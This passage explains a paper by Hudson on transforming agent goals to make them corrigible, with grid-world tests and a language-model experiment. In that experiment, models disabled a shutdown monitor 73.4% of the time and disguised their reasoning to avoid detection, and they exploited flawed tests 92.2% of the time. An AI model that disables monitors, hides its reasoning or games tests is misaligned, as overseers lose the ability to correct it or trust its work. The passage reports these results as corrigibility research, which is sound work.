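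To make the agent's successors corrigible as well, Hudson adds a penalty for creating incorrigible agents. This version assumes that the actions that create such agents are known. Hudson says that fully defining this set of actions is beyond the paper's scope, and suggests starting with those that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. If an agent can rewrite itself in many ways, programmers could have to write another long list.

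Hudson tested the transformation in two small grid worlds and on language models. In the first grid world, which resembles the example above, agents with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended. Other agents almost never did, whether they had ordinary training, extra rewards for updates, or software that forced them to accept designated updates. In the second grid world, a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation.

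In the experiment on language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo had to write code for tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The prompt warned them that another model would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected that they intended to cheat. When the models knew they could disable this monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time. When the prompt instead described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. The transformation made the models more willing to accept shutdown, but their goal still rewarded cheating, and they exploited the tests 92.2% of the time. Because Hudson changed only the prompt, the experiment does not show whether a model trained on the transformed reward would acquire the same disposition.

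The transformation greatly reduces one kind of hand-coding. Designers don't need to list every way an agent might block a correction, including ways that only the agent would notice. But they must choose the channels, decide who may use them, and make sure that the agent's estimates of Q are accurate. Hudson warns that whoever controls a channel could use it to replace a beneficial goal with one that serves private interests. The channel also needs a definition that remains valid when the agent's hardware or its physics changes. Defining it as a particular wire has the same problem as defining Cai's goal unit as twelve particular tiles.
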